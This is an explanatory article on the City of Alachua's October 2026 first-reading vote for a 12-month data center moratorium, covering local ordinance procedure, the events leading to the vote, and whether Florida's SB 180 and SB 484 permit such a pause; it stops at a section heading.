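# Alachua, Florida's 12-month data center moratorium: the October 2026 vote and how a Florida city pauses data centers

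## Alachua, data centers and how a Florida city makes its rules

On October 5, 2026, the City Commission of Alachua, a small city in north central Florida, voted for a 12-month moratorium on data center development. A moratorium is a temporary halt, set by ordinance (a local law), on accepting, reviewing or approving one kind of development. The vote was near-unanimous, according to Rodriguez-Escamilla's *Alachua City Commission approves first reading of 12-month moratorium on data centers* (2026). This was a first reading, and a Florida city ordinance becomes law only if the commission passes it at a second reading.

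### The city and the county

Alachua lies at the junction of Interstate 75 and U.S. Highway 441, just northwest of Gainesville. The state's Office of Economic and Demographic Research put its population at 11,353 on April 1, 2025. Under the city charter, a mayor and four commissioners govern Alachua, each for a three-year term. They appoint a city manager, who runs the departments but has no vote. According to the city's *City Commission* page, all five seats are at-large, so each member represents the whole city.

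Alachua has a lot of industrial land for its size. The City of Alachua's *Data and Analysis for Evaluation & Appraisal Update to the Comprehensive Plan* (2020) lists about 2,450 acres as Industrial on its land-use map, some 11 percent of the city. Only about 1,250 acres were in industrial use at the time, so there was probably plenty of room left. Dollar General, Walmart and Sysco already had distribution centers there, with more than 2,500 jobs among them. Wisener's *Economic Development Report 2026* (2026) lists among the highlights of 2025 a groundbreaking for a 707,000-square-foot food distribution center and the opening of another of 250,000 square feet. A large data center needs a similar site but far more electricity.

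The city also runs its own utilities. Its code, republished on the website Zoneomics, covers electric, water and wastewater service, and Alachua Chronicle has reported that the commission considered raising water and wastewater charges by ordinance. The five commissioners who decide whether a data center may open in Alachua would therefore also set the price of its city water.

Alachua County and the city of Alachua are separate governments. The county has 298,485 residents, including the city's, but only 114,715 of them live outside any city, on what Florida calls unincorporated land. The county's land-use rules apply there, requiring new development "in the unincorporated area" to meet the county code. A city moratorium on data centers therefore applies only within city limits, where a county rule against them would have no force.

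People do not always agree on where the city boundary runs. Mainstreet Daily News' *Residents raise AI data center concerns in Alachua* describes local worry about a data center on a 104-acre property. Anna Prizzia, a county commissioner, told residents that the site was in the city and the decision was the city's. Dan Rittenhouse, vice president of a local homeowners association, said that only two of the parcels were in the city and the rest were unincorporated. If he is right, a project on the whole site would need approval from both governments. The boundary also changes as the city annexes land. Between 2013 and 2019 it annexed several hundred acres through eleven ordinances, and annexed land moves from the county's land-use categories to the city's.

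### What a data center is

A data center is a building, or part of one, that mainly houses equipment for processing, storing and sending digital information. Taken literally, this definition covers many ordinary rooms. WUSF (2026) quoted an official in another Florida city whose IT staff had told him that City Hall probably had a data center. Residents object to large data centers, particularly those that companies now build for artificial intelligence.

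AI work runs on chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training a large model uses thousands of these chips for weeks or months, and answering users' requests uses others around the clock. A single chip can draw 700 watts or more, about as much as a small microwave oven running continuously. A cabinet of recent AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with perhaps 5 to 10 for a cabinet of ordinary business servers.

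Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat inside the chips, which slow down or fail unless the heat is removed. Operators blow cold air through the cabinets or, at the highest densities, pipe liquid to the chips. The heat must then leave the building. Some cooling systems evaporate water, which takes less electricity but uses up the water. Others recirculate liquid in a closed loop and rely on fans and chillers, which saves water but generally takes more electricity. A data center's power demand is therefore a poor guide to its water demand unless the cooling design is also known.

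A data center's size is usually given in megawatts. A megawatt is one million watts and measures the rate of electricity use, much as gallons per minute measures the flow of water. A Florida home uses around 1,100 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of about 1.5 kilowatts, so one megawatt matches the average draw of roughly 660 homes. Florida law defines a data center as "large-scale" if its expected monthly peak is at least 50 megawatts, which matches the average draw of about 33,000 homes.

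Alachua has about 4,300 households, based on the 2.65 people per household in the city's own planning data, and together they draw an average of about 6.5 megawatts. One data center at the 50-megawatt threshold, running at full capacity, would draw as much as about 33,000 homes, or between seven and eight times as much as every home in the city. The gap would be smaller, though still large, on the hottest August afternoons, when homes all run their air conditioners at once while a data center's load stays fairly level.

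### The plan and the regulations

Two sets of rules govern what an owner may build on land in Florida. The higher-ranking set is the comprehensive plan, a long-range document that every city and county must have and that sets the kinds of use allowed in each area. The City of Alachua's *Comprehensive Plan* has 15 elements, or chapters, on subjects such as housing, transportation, conservation and property rights, and all development in the city must be consistent with it. The chapter on future land use matters most for data centers. Its map puts every parcel in a category, such as Industrial or Agriculture, which covers nearly half the city.

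The land development regulations are the zoning and building rules that carry out the plan. They divide the land into zoning districts, list the uses permitted in each and set standards for buildings. According to the City of Alachua's *General Provisions*, the City Commission adopts these regulations under the state constitution and Florida's Community Planning Act.

The commission also makes the final decision on the plan, but the process takes longer. Alachua County (2026) described the process for amending its own plan in a notice to residents. The county's planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation. The county commissioners then hold a first hearing to send the amendment to state agencies for review, and a second after that review to decide whether to adopt it. The city follows a similar process for major plan amendments, with its Planning & Zoning Board in the advisory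 role. A change to the regulations alone does not go to the state agencies.

Alachua is revising its plan. State law requires each local government to evaluate its plan at least once every seven years, and the current round began in December 2025, according to the City of Alachua's *Our Alachua* (2026) page. The draft contains new language on data centers. Sierra Club's *If Alachua Doesn’t Ban Data Centers, It Is Opening the Door* (2026) reports that the draft would allow them on Industrial land and leave water, electricity, noise and heat to later rules. The post is advocacy from a group that wants data centers kept out altogether, but it illustrates the different roles of the plan and the regulations. The plan would decide whether a data center may go on industrial land, and the regulations would set the conditions. Sierra Club objects that once the plan allows data centers, only the conditions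 are left to debate.

Alachua County's position is that data centers are not allowed if neither its plan nor its code mentions them. The code allows an unlisted use if it is similar to a listed one, but the county says large data centers are not similar to any listed use, given their size, operating hours and demands on public services. To build one, a company would first need the county to change both its plan and its code. This reading is reasonable, but an applicant could contest the county's judgment about similarity. In Tallahassee, the city manager said that existing rules already made data centers impossible there, and a city commissioner told him he was wrong, WTXL reported.

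### How an ordinance passes

Section 166.041 of the Florida Statutes sets the minimum procedure for city ordinances. A city may add steps but may not drop any. Syfert's *Florida Statute 166.041* (2025), a law firm's copy of the section with notes on court cases, has the text as of 2025.

The ordinance must be in writing and cover one subject, which its title must state clearly. At least ten days before adoption, the city publishes a newspaper notice that gives the title, the time and place of the meeting, and a statement that the public may attend and be heard. By the day of the notice, the city must also post a business impact estimate on its website, covering the likely cost to private businesses and the number of businesses affected. According to the City of Alachua's *Business Impact Estimate* page, this requirement comes from a state law that took effect in October 2023. Some ordinances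 are exempt, though fewer than when the law took effect.

The commission then takes up the ordinance on two separate days. Alachua's charter is stricter than the statute because it requires two meetings at least two weeks apart. If commissioners revise the text between meetings, someone has to read the amendment aloud in full. Counting from October 5, the earliest possible second reading of the data center moratorium was October 19. Much of the city's land-use business follows a similar schedule. When the commission amended its land development regulations in 2025 to encourage mixed-use building, Alachua County Today reported a 3-1 vote at first reading and a second, final reading set for September 8.

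A heavier procedure applies when an ordinance changes the list of permitted, conditional or prohibited uses in a zoning category (a conditional use is one that needs special approval). The city must then:

- hold two advertised public hearings, at least ten days apart;
- hold at least one of them after 5 p.m. on a weekday, unless a majority plus one of the commission votes for another time;
- advertise each hearing, in print at no less than two columns by ten inches, away from the legal notices and classified ads. Mailing a notice to every affected landowner is the alternative.

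On paper, a moratorium leaves the list of uses alone and only stops the city from acting on applications, but Florida courts have given that distinction little weight. In *City of Sanibel v. Buntrock* (1981), a state appeals court concluded that Sanibel had to comply with section 166.041 before it could pass an emergency one-year moratorium on building permits. An opinion in a 1994 Broward County case went further, stating that courts have generally thrown out city ordinances that substantially impair the use of land if the city skipped the heavier procedure. A cautious city attorney would therefore hold both advertised hearings before the city adopted a data center moratorium.

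Giving notice of a hearing costs a city little. A notice that the City of Alachua (2026) prepared for a February hearing on a land-use map change measured two columns by 11.5 inches and was priced at $235.75. But breaking the notice rules can invalidate an ordinance. In 1990 a federal court declared a Boynton Beach zoning ordinance null and void after the city conceded that it had not followed them.

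Three of Alachua's five commissioners make a quorum, and an ordinance needs a majority of the quorum present, so two votes could pass one if only three members attend. In September 2026, the absence of three members, including Mayor Walter Welch, left a commission meeting without a quorum. The Independent Florida Alligator's *Alachua City Commission cancels second data center meeting* (2026) describes residents' confusion at the abrupt cancellation. An ordinance takes effect ten days after the commission passes it, unless its text sets a different date.

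Four of Alachua's five commissioners can pass an emergency ordinance at a single meeting, but this faster process does not suit a 12-month pause. State law bars them from using it to change a zoning category's list of uses, and under the city charter, emergency ordinances lapse on the 61st day, except for emergency spending measures.

### What separates a moratorium from a ban

A moratorium pauses the city's own handling of applications. A typical draft from Hamilton County, Florida, posted online by the river conservation group WWALS (2026), would halt the "acceptance, review, processing or approval" of applications while the county studies the subject. The draft also includes a warning to landowners that the study could lead to anything from lighter regulation to heavier regulation "and possibly prohibition".

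That open ending is part of what makes a pause lawful. Another page of the county's papers, also posted by WWALS, cites a 2004 appeals court decision, *WCI Communities v. City of Coral Springs*, for the rule that a moratorium must be meant to preserve the status quo and must be rationally related to an attempt to change the regulations. A city that declared a pause without intending to write new rules would have trouble meeting that test.

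A ban is one of the possible new rules, and it has no end date. The Sierra Club proposes adding one sentence to Alachua's comprehensive plan that would keep large-scale data centers out of every land-use category. A pause can lead to a ban. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, a guide for local campaigners.

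A moratorium can also lead to milder rules, as an earlier one in Alachua did. Alachua County Today's *Development moratorium lifted* recounts how the city followed that building pause with permanent standards around the I-75 interchange. Listed types of business could no longer open within 2,000 feet of the interchange, but others could still build there.

Refusing a project is different again, because commissioners apply existing rules to a single application and the next applicant can still try. Alachua had no project to refuse in May 2026, when City Manager Rodolfo Valladares said that no one had applied to build a data center. Doleatto (2026), in *North Port Advances 18-Month Data Center Moratorium*, reported that a pause in North Port, in southwest Florida, would delay final approval of a pending 896,000-square-foot data center. The delay would not amount to the city refusing the project.

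Land under a moratorium keeps its existing zoning. A rezoning, by contrast, moves a parcel into a different district with its own list of allowed uses, which applies until the commission changes it. If the twelve months end and the commission has neither extended the moratorium nor adopted new rules, the city resumes handling applications under the old rules.

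## From a land listing to the October 5 vote

### The listing

Alachua's dispute over data centers began on February 13, 2026, when Eric Ligman of My Gainesville Realty put 104 acres up for sale as a "high megawatt data center development site". The land, at the Phoenix Commercial Park, lies along U.S. 441 just east of San Felasco Tech City, a technology business campus. By May the label had changed to "industrial redevelopment opportunity", but Mainstreet Daily News noticed that the listing's web address still contained the original data center title.

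The site probably already has a large building on it. Dan Rittenhouse, the homeowners association vice president who disputed where the city boundary runs, described it as a 200,000-square-foot facility, and a reader commented under the Mainstreet story that the place had been empty for years. A building that size has floor space equal to about 4 percent of the 104 acres. A buyer would have plenty of room to expand, which was one of Rittenhouse's worries.

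The online petition *Stop Data Center Installation near San Felasco*, started by residents, said the marketing emphasized the size of the unbroken tract, its capacity for a high electrical load and its abundant water, all of which a large data center needs. The petition also called the project a "proposed hyperscale industrial data center" (hyperscale is the industry's word for the largest class). "Proposed" was too strong, because an advertisement shows what kind of buyer a seller hopes to attract, not that such a buyer exists.

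Besides their concerns about water and power, the petitioners expected harm to health and property values, few jobs and little revenue. They also objected that the operator could still collect economic incentives from the county. Over the next three months, residents took their concerns to the City Commission, the city's Planning & Zoning Board and the Alachua County Commission.

### The May 18 meeting

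The city and county commissions had planned a joint meeting on May 18 to discuss the rumored data center. The county asked for a new date, so the city commission held a regular meeting without the subject on its agenda. Dozens of residents still came and spent hours speaking against the idea, according to a report by TV station WCJB, which Saive (2026) reposted as *Rumor of a Data Center in the City of Alachua, FL Debunked*. Mainstreet counted over a dozen speakers against it during public comment.

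City Manager Rodolfo Valladares, who had been given the job permanently only a few weeks before the listing appeared, told them that the city had received no application or proposal for the site and that any project there would require working with the county. His answer is good evidence that no developer had begun the formal process. But a buyer could have been privately interested, and the seller was trying to attract a project, so calling the rumor "debunked" goes a little too far.

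Rittenhouse was more sympathetic to data centers than most critics. He said he worked for a technology company that relies on data centers like the one people feared, and he accepted that they can bring economic benefits. He wanted the city to consider the long-term load on its infrastructure, and he estimated water use at 1 to 1.5 million gallons a day for the existing facility and up to six times that if the whole site were in use.

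Tamara Robbins, an Alachua resident, suggested a moratorium, which she said the city could adopt in accordance with SB 180, a 2025 state law that limits new local restrictions on development. Commissioner Jacob Fletcher said the same law prevented the city from acting. Alachua had joined a lawsuit against SB 180 in September 2025. City Attorney Scott Walker told the meeting to prepare for further changes on July 1. One reader of the Mainstreet story asked whether commissioners knew about SB 484, the new state law on data centers that would take effect on that date. The commission took no step toward a moratorium that night.

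Mayor Walter Welch discouraged more people from speaking, saying he had the right to run the meeting as he wished and wanted to move it along. Fletcher disagreed and encouraged residents to take part.

The exchange was one of several that year about how the commission treats the public. Mainstreet Daily News reported that the mayor had also interrupted public comment at the previous commission meeting. In December 2025 the commission had shut down a workshop on its public records policy, and in an August 2026 survey 81 percent of respondents said they would watch government meetings if the city livestreamed them. Growth was already contentious too, with disputes over two developments, Tara and Farmlands. The commission approved Farmlands in August, along with higher utility rates. For people who had followed those disputes, an assurance alone that no application existed understandably did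 not settle the matter.

Fletcher also brought up an email from Anna Prizzia, the county commissioner who had told residents that the site was in the city. Prizzia wrote that no data centers had been approved and that the county was working on language to restrict and prohibit "resource-intensive and extractive facilities". She expected a data center to affect the whole region and hoped the city would be "diligent in protecting our resources".

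### The county's position in June

The county set out its own position within a few weeks. At the county commission's June 9 meeting, communications director Mark Sexton told residents about a new written update on data centers, according to Alachua County's *Highlights from the June 9, 2026 County Commission Meeting* (2026). In the update, the county interpreted its plan and code as not allowing large-scale data centers and added that county commissioners were themselves concerned about such facilities. Any change in the rules would go through the same public hearings whether a private applicant or county staff requested it.

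How much the county's rules affected the 104 acres depends on the disputed boundary, but the city still had a decision to make either way. If Prizzia was right that the site is in the city, the county's rules did not apply to it. If Rittenhouse was right, they closed off most of the parcels and left a developer with only the two inside the city. The developer could then have tried to build on those two alone, asked the county to change its rules, or asked the city to annex the rest.

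Alachua County also noted that the new state law would still let local governments decide, through their own plans and codes, where large data centers may go. The county was more hopeful about local power than Fletcher had been in May. The law took effect on July 1, which may partly explain why a pause seemed possible in September.

### Two meetings in September

By September, opponents were also objecting to the city's draft comprehensive plan, which would allow data centers on industrial land. The Sierra Club urged residents to attend the Planning & Zoning Board's September 8 meeting and ask the board, which only advises the commission, to recommend removing data centers from the draft.

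The commission took up data centers six days later, on September 14. At the start of the discussion, Vice Mayor Jennifer Ringersen moved for a 12-month pause on all data center development, during which the city would issue no new permits for data centers. Her motion was narrower than what the Sierra Club wanted because it would pause development for a year without deciding whether data centers belonged in the plan.

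Welch "abruptly" killed the motion that night, according to The Independent Florida Alligator's *Alachua City Commission unofficially tables data center discussion* (2026), and the meeting became a chaotic back-and-forth that left residents confused and commissioners at odds. Tabling a matter means setting it aside, normally by a vote. The word "unofficially" in the headline suggests that the commission set this one aside without a formal vote.

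Mainstreet Daily News gave a quite different account of the same evening, reporting in its headline the next day that Alachua would draft a 12-month moratorium for AI data centers. Both accounts can be true if the mayor stopped the motion but city staff still had to write an ordinance. Later events favor that reading. The commission was due to decide on data centers again at its next meeting, two weeks later, and an ordinance for a 12-month moratorium was ready for a vote a week after that. A motion alone could not have imposed the pause, because the city needed a written ordinance and two readings.

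The planning department also denied rumors that it had an active data center application. This was the city's second denial in four months, and the first had come from a different part of city government. With no application on file, a moratorium would delay no known project, but it would keep a first application from moving ahead while the city decided on its rules.

On September 28 the commission could not meet because Welch, Ringersen and one other commissioner were absent. Residents gathered outside City Hall after the cancellation. The absentees included both the mayor who had ended the motion and the vice mayor who had made it, so the absences can't be read simply as a way to avoid the vote. The Independent Florida Alligator reported that the cancellation also postponed a decision on the city budget, which was arguably more urgent because Florida cities begin their financial year on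 October 1.

### The October 5 vote

The commission met a week later, on Monday, October 5, and approved the moratorium ordinance on first reading in a near-unanimous vote. That means the vote was four to one if everyone attended, or three to one if one member was absent. Either result would be a marked change from September 14, when Ringersen could not get her motion passed, and from May, when a commissioner told residents the city could do little.

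Some residents who had studied the agenda beforehand were still concerned about the ordinance's "verbiage", as Rodriguez-Escamilla put it. The wording matters because a city that stops issuing permits but keeps accepting applications could face a backlog when the year ends. Ringersen's September motion would have stopped new permits, whereas a typical moratorium also stops the city from accepting applications.

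The Sierra Club had warned in September that developers might avoid a rule by changing a project's label or dividing it into phases, and it suggested defining large data centers by measurable thresholds such as electric demand. In Alachua, the label for the same 104 acres had already changed from a data center site to an industrial redevelopment opportunity within about three months.

The residents objected early enough for commissioners to respond, because an ordinance can be amended between its two readings. If the commission passed the ordinance on October 19, the earliest possible date, and set no special starting date, it would take effect on October 29, and a 12-month pause counted from then would last until late October 2027. A later second reading would delay both dates.

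The October 5 vote is the last documented step as of early December 2026. Mainstreet Daily News ran stories involving the city manager through November 19, including one in mid-October about the Tara lawsuits, but none about a second reading on data centers. That is weak evidence that the commission had not voted again, since a routine final vote might not have involved him. Without a second vote in favor, the ordinance is not law and the 12-month moratorium has not begun.

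## Whether Florida law lets a city pause data centers

Commissioner Jacob Fletcher and Tamara Robbins disagreed in May about whether SB 180 allowed a pause, and neither was clearly wrong. As of early December 2026, a Florida city could probably pause data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Whether it could pause smaller ones is less certain, because that depends on how a court would read one sentence of SB 180.

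A Florida city doesn't need a state law permitting a moratorium, because the state constitution guarantees home rule, which lets a city act for municipal purposes unless state law forbids it. A city attorney therefore has to check whether SB 180 forbids the pause and, if so, whether SB 484, the 2026 data center law, lifts that ban. The attorney also has to check whether the pause would violate landowners' rights.

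### The two bans in SB 180

SB 180 became law on June 26, 2025. Its official text, Laws of Florida *Ch. 2025-190* (2025), mostly deals with emergency matters such as shelters, storm debris and construction cranes. Two sections limit local land-use rules, and they differ in ways that matter for a moratorium.

Section 28 concerns three hurricanes of 2024: Debby, Helene and Milton. It applies to counties named in the federal disaster declarations for those storms and to the cities inside them. All 67 Florida counties appear in at least one declaration, according to WUSF's *Judge refuses to halt growth law* (2025), so Alachua is covered. Until October 1, 2027, these governments may not propose or adopt:

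- a moratorium on building or rebuilding "any property damaged by such hurricanes";
- a "more restrictive or burdensome" amendment to the comprehensive plan or land development regulations;
- a "more restrictive or burdensome" procedure for reviewing or approving site plans and development permits.

Section 18 is a permanent rule that applies for a year after any hurricane makes landfall. It covers counties named in the federal disaster declaration that lie at least partly within 100 miles of the path the storm took while it was a hurricane, and the cities in those counties. It forbids nearly the same measures, but its ban on moratoriums extends to "any property", damaged or not.

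| | Section 28 | Section 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Storms | Debby, Helene and Milton | Any hurricane that meets the distance and declaration tests |
| Period | August 1, 2024 to October 1, 2027 | One year from landfall |
| Moratorium ban covers | Property those storms damaged | Any property |
| Who may sue | A resident or business owner in the city or county | Any person |
| Written notice | Optional, but it gives the city a chance to avoid fees | Required 14 days before a suit |

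No hurricane made landfall in the United States in 2025, so only a 2026 storm could have blocked Alachua's October vote under section 18. A city attorney would need to check that season's tracks and declarations. If a hurricane triggered section 18 during the pause, the city could probably keep its moratorium, because the section bars only proposing or adopting one. But for a year it could not extend the pause or adopt stricter permanent rules, unless it had sent a plan amendment to the state's reviewing agencies before landfall.

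If section 18 does not apply, the city can avoid section 28's moratorium ban fairly easily by exempting hurricane-damaged property, as Palm Beach County's draft moratorium does. If Alachua's moratorium has no such exemption, the 104 acres on U.S. 441 could become a test case. The site probably has a large building on it, and an owner might be able to show storm damage, since section 28 sets no minimum amount.

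Section 28's other two bans are harder to avoid because they aren't limited to damaged property. An order to stop accepting applications could count as a more burdensome review procedure. If the city writes the pause into its zoning code, the pause could also count as a more restrictive regulation.

The city's best answer is that legislators dealt with moratoriums separately in section 28, which bans them only on damaged property. That limit would have no effect if every moratorium were already illegal as a burdensome procedure, and judges try to avoid reading a statute that way. Section 18 of the same act also supports the city's reading because it bans moratoriums on any property after future storms, so legislators knew how to write a broader ban and did not use one in section 28.

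This is a good argument, but a developer would ask the courts to treat the moratorium as a zoning change, as Florida courts have done when deciding which notice rules a city must follow. If they agreed, the exemption for damaged property would not be enough to save the pause.

### How a challenger would use SB 180

SB 180 relies heavily on private lawsuits. An out-of-state developer with no business in Alachua might not qualify to sue under section 28, but it could look for a resident who would. The plaintiffs in a section 28 case in Palm Coast include both a developer and residents. In an order posted by FlaglerLive, the judge noted that the count seeking an injunction seemed to be on behalf of the residents.

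Once a complaint shows a violation, the plaintiff is entitled to a preliminary injunction, which would stop the city from enforcing the moratorium while the case continues. Plaintiffs in other cases usually have to prove more, including harm that money could not repair later. For a 12-month pause, the injunction could matter more than the final judgment, because the 12 months could run out before the city won the case.

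A successful plaintiff can also recover attorney fees and costs. Section 28 has no matching provision for a city that wins, so a small city has to pay its own lawyers either way and may have to pay the plaintiff's too if it loses.

The city can avoid paying the other side's fees if it withdraws a proposed moratorium within 14 days of written notice. If it has already adopted the moratorium, it has 14 days to announce a repeal and another 14 to complete it. The repeal deadline would be tight in Alachua, because the charter's two-week gap between readings presumably applies to a repeal as well. If commissioners announced the repeal and held the first vote on day 14, the earliest second vote would fall on day 28, the last day allowed.

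### SB 484 and the 50-megawatt line

SB 484 passed the House 92 to 16 and the Senate 31 to 6, according to a commentary critical of SB 180 in The Invading Sea (2026). Under the bill's land-use clause, section 163.326 of the Florida Statutes, local governments "shall maintain the authority" over planning and land development regulation "granted by law with respect to large load customers" (Florida Legislature, *An act relating to data centers*, enrolled text, 2026).

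A large load customer is one whose monthly peak, measured as the highest average load over any 15 minutes, is expected to be at least 50 megawatts at a single location. Companies that share a site under a colocation agreement count together, so ten tenants drawing 6 megawatts each would make a 60-megawatt customer. An owner's separate locations are counted separately. The act also forbids customers from splitting the load at one location into smaller connections to stay under the threshold. The definition does not depend on which utility supplies the power, so it should cover customers of a city-owned utility like Alachua's.

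Most of SB 484 took effect on July 1, 2026, but the land-use clause took effect as soon as the bill became law. Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 484* (2026) page dates the chapter number, 2026-65, to May 8, so the clause was already in force on May 18, when Fletcher said the city could not act. His view had some basis, because the clause relies on a definition of "large load customer" that did not take effect until July 1.

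The argument that SB 484 frees cities to pause large data centers has four premises:

1. SB 180 would otherwise stop a city from adopting stricter rules for data centers before October 2027.
2. Under SB 484, a later law on a narrower subject, cities keep their regulatory authority over large load customers.
3. When two statutes conflict, courts generally apply the later and more specific one.
4. A temporary halt on applications is a use of that regulatory authority.

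If all four hold, a city may pause large data centers despite SB 180. Palm Beach County staff made much the same argument in their *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026), which proposed a one-year pause. They reasoned that the pause and any later rules would not conflict with SB 180 because SB 484 came after section 28 and put no limits on the county's authority over large load customers. As a precaution, they still exempted storm-damaged property and limited the pause to data centers of 50 megawatts or more.

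Other parts of SB 484 give the argument some support. In the findings that introduce the land-use clause, legislators said they intended local plans and regulations to address the problems of large loads, including environmental effects and strain on infrastructure. Another section forbids water permits for large data centers where local zoning and the local plan prohibit the use, which makes sense only if some local governments can prohibit it.

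Governor Ron DeSantis put it more directly when he signed the bill, saying that local governments "maintain the authority to reject data center development in their communities", according to Baxtel, a data center trade site. A governor's statement is weak evidence of what legislators meant, but it would make a state objection to a local pause awkward. Walton County, in the Panhandle, cited the new law by chapter number as specific authority for an ordinance that bans data centers altogether.

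### Three objections to relying on SB 484

A developer could argue that SB 484's clause lets cities "maintain" only the authority "granted by law," which SB 180 had already reduced, so SB 484 restores none of it. The city could reply that this reading makes the clause pointless, but the clause could still have a purpose. SB 484 created new state rules on electricity and water, and someone might have argued that they replaced local zoning. FSU College of Law's *Local Governments Still Matter* explains that the act does not replace local land-use regulation with a statewide siting process. The clause would be useful for ruling out such a replacement, even if SB 180 still applied in full.

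**SB 484 does not mention SB 180.** Legislators often write "notwithstanding" when they want one provision to override another. They used the word in SB 180 but left it out of the land-use clause. Courts are also reluctant to find that a new statute has implicitly repealed an older one. The city would answer that it needs only an exception for one kind of customer, which leaves SB 180 in force for everything else. That is a smaller step than a repeal, but a court would still have to infer the exception.

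**The clause covers only large loads.** This objection seems decisive for data centers below 50 megawatts. SB 484 doesn't help a city pause them, so the city has to rely on its reading of section 28.

For large data centers, the city seems to have the stronger argument, mainly because of the findings. It would be odd for legislators to direct, with immediate effect, that local rules address these facilities while leaving cities unable to adopt stricter rules for almost 17 months. But lawyers could reasonably disagree. FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis signs bill regulating costs, water use tied to large-scale data centers* reported that Pinellas County officials were waiting for legal opinions on whether the new law overrode parts of SB 180. WUSF's earlier *Pinellas commissioner seeks to block data centers despite state law* (2026) described a ban there as impossible under SB 180, but it appeared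 on May 5, just before SB 484 received its chapter number, and did not discuss the new clause.

### A 10-megawatt project and a 60-megawatt project

Suppose Alachua pauses all data centers but exempts storm-damaged property. Two companies each want to build a data center on undamaged industrial land, one with a peak load of 60 megawatts and the other with 10. A resident who supports both projects sues under section 28.

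The city has two defenses against the challenge over the 60-megawatt project, and the developer has to defeat both. The city can argue that section 28 does not apply to moratoriums on undamaged property and, if the judge disagrees, that SB 484 preserved its authority over this customer anyway.

For the 10-megawatt project, the city can use only the argument about undamaged property. If the judge treats the pause as a more burdensome procedure, the city loses. It might still enforce the moratorium against larger projects if the judge is willing to separate the valid part of the ordinance from the invalid part.

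The result is a little perverse from the residents' point of view, because 10 megawatts is a lot of power in Alachua, about one and a half times the average draw of all the city's homes combined. A project announced at 45 megawatts with room to grow would also be hard to classify, because the definition depends on the "anticipated" peak load without specifying whose estimate counts or how far ahead to look.

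### What the courts have done with SB 180

Alachua and other local governments have tried to overturn the restriction. Twenty-five cities and counties sued the state in Leon County on September 29, 2025, according to WUWF's *25 cities and counties, including Manatee, are suing the state* (2025). Their lawyers at Weiss Serota Helfman Cole & Bierman argued in the *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that SB 180 violated the constitutional rule that a law must keep to one subject, imposed an improper unfunded mandate (a duty without the money to carry it out) and intruded on home rule. They also argued that it conflicted with the Community Planning Act, the state law under which cities write their plans.

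In December, Judge Angela Dempsey refused to block SB 180 while the case continued, calling a temporary injunction "an extraordinary and drastic remedy", WUSF reported. The state's lawyer had argued that local governments may not spend public money challenging laws that affect their own duties. Jamie Cole, representing the cities and counties, said it was unclear whom a rule had to burden to be illegal. For example, a rule that allows denser apartments might reduce the burden on developers but increase it for neighbors.

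On March 31, 2026, Dempsey dismissed four of the five counts in the main complaint, leaving only the claim about an unfunded mandate, according to Hoodline's *Tallahassee Judge Guts Challenge to Florida Growth Law, but Fight Rages On* (2026), an article labeled as AI-assisted. She also let Rachel Hildebrand, an Orange County resident, pursue two claims, that SB 180 is arbitrary and that it is unconstitutionally vague. Hildebrand could sue because she owned property across the street from land that SB 180 might let a developer build on more intensively. Her vagueness claim could help cities considerably if it succeeds. But there was no known final ruling by early December, so Alachua could not count on SB 180 being struck down.

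Ocoee, a city west of Orlando, had instead brought an administrative challenge. In an August 2025 letter, the Florida Department of Commerce, which reviews local plans, told Ocoee that SB 180 made its revised comprehensive plan void. The city argued that the department had in effect made a general rule without the required rulemaking process. Administrative Law Judge E. Gary Early rejected that argument in November, finding that the letter addressed only Ocoee's plan. FlaglerLive quoted him as writing that the department had reached its decision "rightly or wrongly", so his ruling did not settle how broadly SB 180 applies.

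The Ocoee case shows a risk that applies more to permanent rules than to a pause. If Alachua amended its comprehensive plan to keep data centers out, the Department of Commerce could object during the state review, as it did in Ocoee. A moratorium adopted as an ordinary ordinance doesn't go through that review, so a resident or business owner would have to challenge it in court.

In 2026, legislators considered SB 840, which would have reduced the area SB 180 covered and shortened its restrictions. Senator Nick DiCeglie, who had sponsored SB 180, proposed the bill. The Senate passed it in February, but it stalled in the House. A developer could argue that legislators therefore meant to leave SB 180 intact when they passed SB 484 in the same session. SB 840's failure is weak evidence of that, because bills fail for many reasons and this one dealt with all kinds of development, not just data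 centers.

Two rulings in August 2026 were worse for cities. In the Palm Coast case, Judge Sandra Upchurch ruled that higher impact fees, which developers pay toward roads, parks and fire service, were a more burdensome land development regulation. The three fees had risen by a total of $5,881 for a single-family home. The city disagreed and was considering an appeal, according to Palm Coast Observer's *Judge rules Palm Coast impact fee increases violate state law* (2026). A developer will argue that if a fee increase can be a land development regulation, a complete halt on applications must be one too.

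In the other ruling, Judge Brian Sandor struck down an Orange County ordinance meant to stop suburban housing on 1,300 acres of cattle pasture (Garcia, 2026, *Senate Bill 180 strikes again*). Neither August case involved a moratorium or a data center, and neither judge had to consider SB 484. The rulings make a pause on small data centers look riskier, but they weaken the argument for pausing large ones much less.

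The law could change again before a 12-month pause ends. Garcia (2026), in *A rewrite of Florida’s growth management laws could be coming in 2027*, reported that the new Senate president, Jim Boyd, expected "some initiatives" on growth management but did not yet know what they would be. Boyd kept Senator Stan McClain, who has sponsored several bills favorable to developers, as chair of the committee that handles growth management. A new law could either clarify that cities may pause data centers or take that power away.

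### Lawsuits against data center moratoriums

As of early December 2026, no Florida data center moratorium was known to have drawn a lawsuit or state objection. That is mildly reassuring for Alachua, but most of the moratoriums were only months old, and a developer may choose to wait out a one-year pause rather than pay for a lawsuit.

A rural county in North Texas approved a moratorium and withdrew it about two weeks later, after a developer sued for $100 million in damages, according to FlaglerLive's *Texas County Rescinds Its Data Center Moratorium After $100 Million Lawsuit* (2026). The case suggests how quickly a large claim can lead a small government to reverse a decision, but it is a poor guide to Florida law because Texas counties have much weaker land-use powers than Florida cities.

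Other developers have sued in federal court, arguing that moratoriums target them and deny them due process, the constitutional protection against arbitrary government action. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes such suits across the country. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reported that a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one partly because the developer was inconsistent about what property interest it had. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer may refile.

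Alachua is relatively well placed against this kind of claim because, according to city officials, it had no data center application on file. A developer can't easily claim that a city singled out its project if the city didn't know the project existed.

### Property rights and the choice of 12 months

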